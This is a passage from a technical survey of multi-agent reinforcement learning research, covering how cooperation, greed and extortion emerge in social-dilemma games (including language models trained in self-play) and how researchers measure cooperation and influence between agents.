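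The boundaries between the regimes are also relative. Yamaguchi uses the 60th percentiles of the success rates and stability values as a reference point, and counts a combination as fragile if it lies within about 0.4 of that point. Around 40 per cent of the combinations will exceed each percentile however well or badly the agents do, and a different choice of grids would move the boundaries. The evidence on stability is also inconsistent. The main text describes stability as falling with grid size, but the appendix reports larger error variance on the two smaller grids and small, often nearly flat variance on the two larger ones, which by the formula should make the larger grids more stable.

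Some of the fall in success may come from how Yamaguchi measured success. At the lowest density, the 8-by-8 grid holds 2 agents and the 32-by-32 grid holds 32. If each agent reached the goal 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, all of them would succeed in 90 per cent of episodes with 2 agents but in only 19 per cent with 32. Episodes also end once the agents' total reward reaches 80 per cent of the number of agents. With 2 agents, both must arrive to reach that total, but a larger group can reach it while some agents are still on their way. If this rule also applied in testing, it would have lowered the success rate of large groups. A high success rate also does not demonstrate coordination, since two agents on 64 cells can both reach a goal while ignoring each other.

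Yamaguchi also removed the labels, so the network could no longer tell the agents apart. The success rate and the stability index then stayed flat across densities, and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift. This test covered only the two smaller grids, with 25 seeds. It shows that the pattern depends on the labels, but not that removing them eliminates non-stationarity. Without labels, all agents face the same averaged probabilities, but those probabilities still change as the common policy changes.

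### Language models that learn to take everything

Mixed-motive games give agents much more to gain at each other's expense than the climbing game or the grid does, and ordinary learning in them often ends in defection. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether this also happens to language models, which start out with a tendency to cooperate. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The models played each game several times, and the learning algorithm reinforced whatever earned a player more than the average of those attempts. Each model played against its own latest version, so the two players again shared parameters, but each learned from its own reward.

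One of the games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 used earlier. In another, called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in every round. Each player is dealt a hand (rock, paper or scissors), and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players see only their own hand, so they have to communicate to find out who values the coins more. They send one message each and then state how many coins they want. If their demands add up to more than ten, they get coins in proportion to what they asked for. The average payoff is highest, at 50, when the player who values the coins more takes all ten and gets 100 while the other gets 0. If the other player also demands ten, each gets five coins, so that player gains 5 and its partner loses 50.

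All the models converged to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

As a remedy, Piche and colleagues adapted an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the average. Ordinary training reinforces player 1's move in round t by its own advantage, A¹_t. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

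A¹_t + β · γ · A²_t · Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} · A¹_k

where A²_t is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the new term, and the sum collects player 1's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds weighted most. Suppose a move costs player 1 one point (A¹_t = −1) and helps player 2 by one (A²_t = 1), with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If things have gone well for player 1 and the sum is 2, the result is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, and training reinforces the generous move. If the sum is −2, the result is −2.8, and training discourages it. The player thus learns to be generous after good rounds and to retaliate after bad ones.

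Piche and colleagues then paired three kinds of trained Qwen agents in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents had learned from their own reward, and the team-reward agents from the sum of both players' rewards. The third kind had been trained with Advantage Alignment.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's mean payoff per round | Second agent's mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
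| Team reward | Team reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Team reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Team reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

An agent trained on team reward loses badly to a greedy one. The joint payoff does not show this loss, because the pair earns 68.1 in total, more than the 55 that two greedy agents earn. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lose little to greedy partners, but they also exploit partners that always cooperate.

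The remedy did not always work. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs broke down. The method also needs the other player's advantages during training, so training is no longer fully independent.

### Cooperation through varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation between agents that had no access to their partners' rewards. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. If both cooperated in a round, each received 1, and if both defected, each received 0. If only one defected, it received 2 and the other received −1. Each agent was a small neural network that remembered the game so far and learned only from its own reward. In terms of the self-interest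 level, each agent kept all of its reward.

Unusually, each learner played half its games with another learner and half with fixed strategies drawn at random. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner had to infer from its partner's moves which kind of partner it had.

Learners trained this way came to cooperate with one another under two algorithms, each run with ten seeds. One was A2C, a standard actor-critic method, and the other was a new method that learns to predict the whole course of a game and uses the predictions to choose actions. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, the learners defected. They also defected when they still played against the fixed strategies but were told at the start of each game whom they were facing.

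To explain this, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages:

1. Agents trained only against random fixed strategies learned to recognise a partner's strategy and to switch to the best reply within a single game. The network's weights stay the same during the game, and only its memory of the moves changes.
2. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. Extortion here means leading the partner to cooperate on unfair terms, so that the extorting agent gets the larger share.
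3. When two such extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards more cooperation. Further training strengthened this, because both earned more.

This also explains why telling agents who their partner was removed the effect. An agent that knows its partner from the start doesn't need to infer a strategy from the partner's moves, so it doesn't develop the adaptability that others could exploit.

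The third stage was reliable only for the new algorithm. A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection. All the evidence comes from one two-player game.

### Exploration when defection damages the environment

In the models of Geng and colleagues, cooperation depends on exploration and on lasting damage from defection. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in a prosperous state, where each gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 1. Any defection moves both agents to a degraded state, where they get nothing and have a 5 per cent chance at each step of returning to the prosperous state.

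With a discount factor of 0.9, two agents that always cooperate expect a return of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 each. A single defection brings an immediate reward of 5 but a total return of only about 16, even if both agents cooperate whenever they are back in the prosperous state, so defecting against a cooperator is a mistake. Against a partner that always defects, however, the environment degrades anyway, and cooperating only reduces an agent's reward by a further 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can therefore both sustain themselves. If the agents cooperate with equal probability, each gains by cooperating more when that probability is above about 48 per cent and by cooperating less when it is below.

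Exploration enters through a bonus for random choices, with strength η. Let z be the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting, and let D be the difference between the returns from cooperating and from defecting. Apart from a constant that sets the speed of learning, Geng and colleagues show that

dz/dt = D − η · z

so a preference fades unless a difference in returns keeps renewing it. Near full defection, D is about −1. If η = 0.5, z settles near −2, which means cooperating around 13 per cent of the time, well below the tipping point. If η = 1.5, the same D allows z to fall only to about −0.67, or 34 per cent. With both agents at 34 per cent, the prosperous state lasts longer and D rises to about −0.56. This in turn allows more cooperation, and the process continues past the tipping point.

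The simulations match this calculation. At η = 0.5, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all of them did except those that completely exclude an action. At η = 3 and 5.5, the bonus also weakened the preference for cooperating, so more exploration is not always better.

Exploration alone did not make cooperation profitable. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and no degraded state, D would be −1 whatever the partner did, and a stronger bonus would only make the agents' choices more random. The analysis also assumes that agents observe the state and estimate the value of their actions much faster than they change their policies, which may not hold for neural networks.

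### Why the outcomes differ

| Training | Partner during training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues, ordinary learning | Latest version of the same model | Greedy play |
| Piche and colleagues, ordinary learning | Latest and older versions of the same model | Greedy play |
| Weis and colleagues, learners only | Another learner | Defection |
| Weis and colleagues, mixed partners | Another learner or a random fixed strategy | Cooperation |
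| Geng and colleagues, moderate exploration | Another learner, in an environment that defection damages | Cooperation |

The learners of Weis and colleagues cooperated in some settings and defected in others, depending on the range of partners and whether the agents knew whom they faced. They used the same algorithms throughout, so decentralised learning cannot explain the difference. In a supporting experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a new model with the ordinary algorithm against a fixed opponent that had already learned to reciprocate through Advantage Alignment, and the new model learned to cooperate. A model trained with the same algorithm against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting learned to exploit it. Ordinary learning moves towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward against the partners it meets, and greedy behaviour is rewarded when those partners do not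 retaliate.

The kind of variety among partners also matters. When Piche and colleagues switched off the Advantage Alignment term, adding older versions of the same model as partners did not prevent greedy play. This is probably because the older versions were all becoming greedy themselves, so the model got little practice with partners that reward cooperation. Some of the random strategies used by Weis and colleagues do reward it. In the games of Geng and colleagues, the environment itself penalizes defection, so agents that defect do worse even without a partner that reciprocates.

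Other differences could also matter. The small networks played 100 rounds and the language models 10, so the small networks had more time to identify a partner and benefit from its cooperation. Large pretrained models also start with habits that small networks lack. Weis and colleagues tested only small networks, but they expect their approach to carry over to large models because these already adapt to the text of a conversation. Training language models against a mixture of learners and random fixed strategies, in games of both lengths, would help separate these explanations.

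## Classifying learned behaviour from play and payoffs

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is one of the two actions, so a researcher can see at every move whether an agent cooperates. In a video game or on a grid, the actions are steps such as "up" or "turn left", and an agent cooperates or competes only through long sequences of them. Researchers first labelled such behaviour by counting events in a particular game. Later they built payoff tables from learned policies, and then measured how a group's rewards vary across its members and over time.

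### Counting events in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen and try to hit a ball past their opponent. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play each other from the screen image alone. The agents learned independently, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of estimates in Q-learning.

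The agent that missed the ball always lost 1. The agent that scored received a reward ρ, which Tampuu and colleagues varied from +1 to −1. At ρ = 1 the rewards are exactly opposed, as in ordinary Pong. At ρ = −1 both agents lose 1 whenever the ball goes out, so both gain from keeping it in play. After training, the agents played ten games at each setting. The researchers counted how often the paddles hit the ball per point, how often the ball bounced off a wall per paddle hit, and how many frames passed before the agent that had just scored served again. The results at seven of the nine settings were:

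| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 113.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 147.69 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 275.90 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 407.64 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433.39 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 591.62 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393.34 |

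At ρ = −1, both paddles sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball back and forth horizontally, which could go on almost indefinitely. At the edge, a random move can displace a paddle in only one direction, so exploration disrupts the rally less. The agents did not reach this position in every rally, which is why the spread is so large.

Rally length does not rise steadily with the incentive to cooperate. It falls from 7.15 to 4.31 hits per point as ρ goes from 1 to 0, and at ρ = −0.5 it is still shorter than in ordinary Pong. Opponents who return the ball well also have long rallies, even though each is trying to win the point. Rally length therefore reflects skill as well as cooperation, so a pair that averages seven hits per point could be either competing skilfully or cooperating.

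In the journal version of the study, which has the same title, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) explain why behaviour may not change gradually even when the reward does. As long as ρ is 0 or more, an agent does best to try to score once the ball is moving. Below 0, both agents would do best to keep the ball in play forever, but if they can't do so reliably, each may be better off competing for the smaller penalty. The dip in the middle could also come partly from weaker training. For the journal version, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that their absolute values had the same total at every setting. The 2015 paper mentions no such step, and without it that total is half as large at ρ = 0 as at 1 or −1.

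When ρ is 0 or below, no rally can bring a positive reward, so the agents avoid serving. In the test games, they still chose at random among four actions, including serving, 1 per cent of the time. An agent that never chooses to serve will therefore do so by accident about once in 400 frames. The average serving times at ρ = 0 and ρ = −1 are both close to this figure. Serving time therefore doesn't show how the two pairs' incentives differ once the ball is moving, when the pair at ρ = 0 has reason to end the rally and the pair at ρ = −1 has reason to prolong it.

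Researchers still design counts for individual games. For *SocialJax*, a suite of nine social-dilemma environments, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) chose one per environment, such as the number of river tiles cleaned in Clean Up and the number of apples left on the map in Commons Harvest. The apple count can mislead because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, it also stays high when agents hardly harvest. In the open version of Commons Harvest, agents trained on a team reward left about 24 apples and had a return of 420. Agents trained to favour the others' rewards over their own left about 38 apples, which made them more cooperative by this measure, but had a return of only 255.

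### Payoff tables from learned policies

A count also doesn't show whether an agent gains from its behaviour, or what the behaviour costs the others. To find out, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, treated whole policies as if they were the two actions of a simple game. They used two grid worlds with two learning agents each:

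- In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 each, which reappear after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a fixed time. Hits bring no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.
- In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there.

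The method has five steps:

1. Train pairs of independent learners under different conditions. In Gathering, the researchers varied how fast apples reappear and how long a hit removes an agent. In Wolfpack, they varied the radius and the bonus for hunting together.
2. Sort the policies into a cooperative and a defecting set. For Gathering, the cooperative set came from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defecting set from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. For Wolfpack, cooperators came from worlds with a large radius and bonus, and defectors from worlds with a small radius and bonus.
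3. Draw policies from the two sets and let them play each other in every combination.
4. Average the returns over many episodes to get four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector.
5. Check that the payoffs form a social dilemma, then compare T with R and P with S to find its type.

If T is greater than R, an agent has a motive to exploit a cooperator, which Leibo and colleagues call greed. If P is greater than S, it has a motive to protect itself from a defector, which they call fear. Their standard examples show the three possible types of social dilemma. In one of these, Chicken, a player does worst when both defect.

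| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced all three types of social dilemma.

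### How the sorting rule affects the label

Each label depends on the second step. Leibo and colleagues formally define cooperative and defecting policies by a count of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam. Policies below one threshold are cooperative, policies above another are defecting, and those in between have no label. In their experiments, however, they sorted policies by the conditions in which the agents had learned. A policy from a world with scarce apples would have counted as defecting even if it rarely fired. The two rules gave matching labels on average, since agents fired more where apples were scarce or removals long, but they could label individual policies differently. Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma for Markov games also starts from two sets of policies "said to implement" cooperation and defection. The researcher must therefore choose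 the labels before computing any payoffs.

In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues instead classified agents by their training, with cooperators trained on a team reward and defectors on individual rewards. They found fear but no greed in the open version of Commons Harvest, because an agent did better to cooperate if all the others did. In the Commons Harvest experiments by Willis and colleagues described earlier, defectors always earned more than cooperators, which implies greed as well. The classification method may not be the only cause of this difference, since the two teams used different versions of the game. But what the cooperators have learned clearly matters, as those in *SocialJax* tended to hold back from harvesting when a defector was present, and a different set of cooperators might have lost less. More recently, in *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a line in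 the prompt to make language-model agents into cooperators or defectors, and their variant of the harvest game showed both greed and fear.

A payoff table doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn, even when the rule for classifying policies is sound. Leibo and colleagues compared two sizes of neural network. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, although both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, aggression is harder to learn because an agent must aim at a moving rival, which a peaceful agent can largely ignore. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

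*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in a Stag Hunt on a 5-by-5 grid. Two independent PPO agents received 25 each for reaching the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for reaching the stag alone. The study's eight variants differed in whether the agents' and the stag's starting positions were fixed or random, and in whether the stag followed the nearest agent or moved at random. In all four variants where the stag followed, the agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In three of the four where it moved at random, they almost always settled for plants, for a combined reward of about 4 instead of 50. Several variants corresponded to the same Stag Hunt payoff table, which can show that both outcomes are stable but not which one the agents will reach.

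### Four measures for a whole group

The two-by-two table doesn't extend directly to larger groups. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, therefore used Schelling diagrams for the payoffs and added four measures of the group's behaviour. For N agents and an episode of T steps, where Rᵢ is agent i's undiscounted return, the measures are, averaged over episodes:

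- Efficiency: U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T, the joint return per step.
- Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Sustainability: S = Σᵢ tᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives its rewards.
- Peace: P = (NT − the total number of steps that agents spend removed from the game) / T, which is the average number of agents in play.

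Suppose four agents have returns of 10, 10, 10 and 10, and another four have 40, 0, 0 and 0. Both groups have a joint return of 40, so their efficiency is the same. In the first group, all the differences are zero, so equality is 1. In the second, the top agent differs by 40 from each of the other three. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it equals 6 × 40 = 240. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so equality is 1 − 240/320 = 0.25.

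As the example shows, equality reaches its minimum of 1/N when one agent takes everything, so values from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes 0 as the value for a complete monopoly, but under the formula above this is only approximately true, and only in large groups. The formula also fails if returns can be negative. In the version of Cleanup used by *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each use of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1, so an agent that only cleans has a negative return. With two agents at 5 and −3, equality would be 1 − 16/8 = −1.

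Sustainability is the average time at which agents receive rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, agents that collect apples evenly throughout score about 500, and agents that strip the map in the first 200 steps score about 100. An agent that never receives a reward has no average reward time, so the researcher has to decide how to treat the three agents with nothing in the example above. The measure also ignores quantity, so a group that collects only a few apples at even intervals scores as well as one that collects hundreds the same way.

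### Why peace is not the same as cooperation

Perolat and colleagues tried the measures on a forerunner of Commons Harvest, where a stripped patch likewise never recovers. Agents can hit one another with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps. The agents were independent learners with deep Q-networks, and training went through three phases:

1. For about 900 episodes, efficiency was high, close to the highest level the group ever reached. The agents moved almost at random at first, so the apples survived. They also learned to stop using the beam, and peace rose.
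2. As the agents became better at finding apples, they stripped the map early in each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
3. From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to remove one another. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

In the third phase, the beam reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time, so the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes peace as a measure of how far policies defect, but here the group did better as peace declined. Counting every use of the beam as defection is reasonable in Gathering but would give the wrong label in this game. In an experiment that included agents that used the beam and agents that didn't,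 replacing one of the first kind with one of the second lowered the returns of all the others after 500 episodes.

The first phase also shows that efficiency can be high without collaboration. Agents that had learned almost nothing and had no way of working together achieved a high joint return because the environment was still intact.

In another experiment, all agents could use the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. If a region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. Equality was lower on these maps than on maps with more entrances or no walls.

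The four measures remain in use, and *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* both report all of them. Some researchers have added measures for what equality of reward leaves out. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* applies the equality formula to work as well as reward. If agents in Clean Up pool their rewards, equality of reward is 1 even if one agent does all the cleaning, but equality of work is low. Cleaning did become concentrated among fewer language-model agents over repeated trials in Guo and colleagues' variant of Clean Up. *Fairness over Equality* points out that researchers rarely consider agents with different reward functions or different possible actions, for which equal returns may not be a sensible standard.

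### Recording who did what to whom

None of the four measures identifies individuals. Peace, for example, is the same whether one agent hits another ten times or ten agents each hit it once. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) provides much more detailed records for a game in which two teams of five fight. Each team has five classes of agent with different abilities, including a Priest that heals allies but can't attack. The software can record 11,192 values per game, and 81 per cent of them show who did what to whom, such as which ally the Priest healed.

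Such records can reveal faults that don't show up in wins and losses. With an earlier version of the training reward, the teams learned to hide at their own end of the map, and the Priest gave most of its healing to allies already at full health. Hawili and colleagues used these findings to change the reward.

They also examined which kinds of teamwork go with strength. They replayed 7,200 games between six learned teams and three scripted ones, and compared 138 team measures with each team's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on game results. Here a correlation of 1 means that every stronger team had more of something, and −1 that it had less:

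| Measure | Rank correlation with Elo |
|---|---|
| Kills per 100 steps | 0.02 |
| Steps in which two or more teammates attacked | −0.02 |
| Deaths per 100 steps | −0.83 |
| Distance between teammates | −0.90 |
| Share of kills with two or more helpers | 0.85 |
| Share of basic healing that restored missing health | 0.90 |

Stronger teams did not attack at the same time more often than weaker ones, even though doing so looks like teamwork. They did stay closer together and more often combined their abilities to make a kill. These patterns are only suggestive. With 138 measures and nine teams, some strong correlations will appear by chance, and only one trend held up after correction for this. The three scripted teams, which were the weakest, relied on one ability for 14 per cent of their kills, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the learned teams. That difference may reflect how the scripts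 were written more than what makes a team strong.

Detailed records of play also need a baseline, such as how often the agents attack at all. A team controlled by the language model Qwen3.5-9B won none of its 90 games. Two or more of its agents dealt damage in the same step only 1.1 times per game, compared with 45.7 for its opponents. This gap doesn't by itself show weaker coordination, because the team's agents also used their basic abilities far less often (31 times per game, compared with 271), and agents that rarely attack will rarely attack together.

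In another comparison, Hawili and colleagues corrected for overlap that would occur by chance. Each agent has one powerful ability that it can use only once every 30 steps. In three games, a human expert controlled all five agents of one team against the strongest learned team, whose five agents shared one network. The expert used 89 per cent of these abilities within four steps of a teammate's, and the learned team 57 per cent. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, Hawili and colleagues shifted each agent's timings by a random amount, 2,000 times. These shifts gave about 60 per cent, so the learned team's timing showed no sign of coordination. The human figure comes from a single player, who had designed the game and had unlimited time to think.

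Even if the agents use their abilities at the same time much more often than they would by chance, they may not be responding to one another. If all five save their strongest ability until an enemy comes into range, they will use it at about the same time because of the enemy, and each might have done the same without its teammates.

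## Measuring whether agents influence one another

In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) simulated predators chasing a fast prey. The learned predators scored far more than scripted ones but had almost no measurable influence on one another, so predators that often catch their prey may not be hunting as a team.

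### High scores with almost no influence

Three predators chased one prey on a bounded plane. The prey could accelerate 33 per cent harder than a predator and had a 25 per cent higher top speed, so a lone predator could hardly catch it. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three received the same reward and the prey received a punishment. Barton and colleagues compared three kinds of predator:

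- Chasers always accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored each other.
- Spring predators also headed for the prey, but simulated springs between them made each one's movement depend on the others' positions and velocities.
- Learned predators trained with MADDPG, the central-critic algorithm mentioned earlier, so they were not independent learners.

The prey learned with MADDPG in every condition. Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 steps. The researchers then switched learning off and recorded ten test episodes of 2,000 steps for each kind of predator.

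All three predators follow the same prey, so their paths will be related even if they ignore each other, as with the simultaneous attacks in the combat game described earlier. To remove this shared influence, Barton and colleagues replaced one predator's behaviour at test time with the motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), which was unrelated to the prey's. They then looked for traces of that motion in the other two predators' paths.

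| Predators | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Influence of the altered predator on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 1.85 | 0.66 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 | Strong |
| Learned | 13.70 | 2.57 | Minimal |

Barton and colleagues say the rewards are log-scaled, but also that the learned predators earned roughly ten times as much as the others. If the figures were natural logarithms, the learned predators would have earned more than 100,000 times as much as the Chasers, though the ranking would be the same.

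The swinging predator could still have influenced the others indirectly, if the prey fled from it and the others followed the prey. The result for Chasers suggests that this effect was small, because Chasers react only to the prey and still showed no influence.

A more serious limitation is that the learned predators had trained only with partners that hunted. They might respond to a hunting partner but ignore one that swings aimlessly. They might also have learned habits in training that fit together without further adjustment. The experiment is good evidence that a high score doesn't prove influence, but much weaker evidence that these predators never responded to one another in a normal hunt.

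### Convergent cross mapping

Barton and colleagues looked for traces of influence between agents using convergent cross mapping, a method that Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012) introduced for animal populations in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*. Ordinary correlation can miss influence. In one example from that paper, two simulated species affect each other at every step, yet their correlation over 1,000 steps is only 0.005, because periods when they rise together alternate with periods when they move in opposite directions.

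The method relies on the fact that an influence leaves traces in whatever it affects. To test whether predator A influences predator B, one therefore tries to work out A's positions from B's. Krakovská, Jakubík and colleagues (2016), in *Causality studied in reconstructed state space. Examples of uni-directionally connected chaotic systems*, set out the algorithm:

1. For each time t, combine E of B's positions, spaced τ steps apart, into a lagged vector: [B(t), B(t−τ), …, B(t−(E−1)τ)]. A single position doesn't show which way B is moving, but several in a row do.
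2. Find the E + 1 other moments at which B's vector was most similar. With E = 3, that means four moments.
3. Look up A's positions at those moments and average them, giving the closest matches the most weight. The result is an estimate of A(t).
4. Repeat this for many times t, and calculate the correlation between the estimates and A's actual positions.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with more data. If A influences B, closer matches become available and the correlation rises towards a limit. This growth is the "convergence" in the name.

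Repeating the test with A and B swapped checks for influence in the other direction. The direction is easy to get wrong, because good estimates of A from B's record are evidence that A influences B. In an example from Sugihara and colleagues, weather influences fish numbers, so the weather can be estimated from fish numbers but not the reverse.

In principle, the method can also distinguish influence from a common cause. Sugihara and colleagues applied it to catches of sardines and anchovies off California, where one species tended to be plentiful when the other was scarce. They found traces of sea temperature in both species' catch records but no trace of either species in the other's record, which suggests that both respond to temperature and don't affect each other.

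The method has several weaknesses that matter for learning agents:

- Very strong influence hides its own direction. Krakovská and colleagues tested nine pairs of chaotic systems in which one drove the other. Cross mapping identified the driver until the pair synchronised, after which each series predicted the other equally well. A robot that copies another exactly could therefore appear to influence it.
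- Randomness blurs the traces, and many learned policies choose actions at random. *Inferring causality from noisy time series data* (2016) reports that the correlations fall steadily as noise increases beyond a low level. It also found cases of weak to moderate influence in which the method got the direction wrong.
- A common rhythm can look like influence. Cobey and Baskerville (2016), in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, simulated two strains of a disease with seasonal transmission. Where the second strain had no effect on the first, the test for growing correlation always found one.

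Ye, Deyle and colleagues added a check on timing in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (2015). An effect comes after its cause, so if A influences B, B's record should give better estimates of A's past than of A's present or future. Cobey and Baskerville found that this check reduced false positives but missed some influences that were weak or in noisy systems.

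The check did not help when behaviour changed during the recording. In 100 simulations with a fixed transmission rate of 0.30, the method missed the real influence 5 times and never reported a false one. At a fixed rate of 0.32, it missed the real influence 12 times and reported 1 false one. When the rate drifted from 0.30 to 0.32, it missed the real influence 29 times and reported 44 false ones. Agents that are still learning change their behaviour in a similar way, so researchers should stop training before they apply the method, as Barton and colleagues did.

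### Mutual information and intervention

In a simulation, researchers can read the agents' policies and set their actions, so they don't have to rely on traces in recorded paths. A common measure of dependence is mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. It builds on entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

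Suppose A picks 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and B copies A's choice 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Each agent's action is 0 or 1 equally often, so H(A) and H(B) are both 1 bit. The two combinations in which the actions match each have probability 0.45, and the other two each have probability 0.05, so the joint entropy is about 1.47 bits. The mutual information is 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if B always copied A, and 0 if B matched A half the time.

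The same 0.53 bits can arise without influence. Suppose both agents watch a lamp that is on half the time, and A always follows it while B follows it 90 per cent of the time. B again matches A in 90 per cent of cases, but would act the same way if A were not there. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter can intervene by setting A's action by coin toss and leaving everything else unchanged. If B copies A, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, but if B follows the lamp, it falls to 0.

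Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this kind of comparison at every step of a game. For agents k and j, they compute how agent j would act after each action that agent k could have taken. They then compare j's response to k's actual action with the average of j's responses to all of k's possible actions, weighted by how likely k was to take each:

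influence of k on j = D_KL[ p(aʲ | aᵏ, sʲ) ‖ p(aʲ | sʲ) ]

Here sʲ is what j observes. The first distribution is j's policy given k's action, and the second is j's policy averaged over k's possible actions. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. For the copying agent, the two distributions are 90/10 and 50/50, and the divergence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. This matches the earlier figure because the average of this measure over k's actions equals the mutual information, as Jaques and colleagues prove. The comparison must also hold j's memory fixed, because earlier events could otherwise affect both agents' actions.

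Jaques and colleagues used the measure to give agents extra reward for influencing others. Five agents with separate networks played Cleanup and Harvest, which are closely related to the Clean Up and Commons Harvest games described earlier. In the basic version, the researchers calculated influence from the other agents' actual policies, which requires centralized training. In another version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions by watching them, and used these predictions to estimate its own influence.

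| Training | Joint return in Cleanup | Joint return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Influence reward from the others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward from each agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

Agents that could see or predict others' actions but received no influence reward did worse than agents that received it, so the reward itself made a difference. The figures come from the best settings found for each method, with five seeds each. For Harvest, Jaques and colleagues also left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had a very high joint return without teamwork, because one fewer agent was overharvesting.

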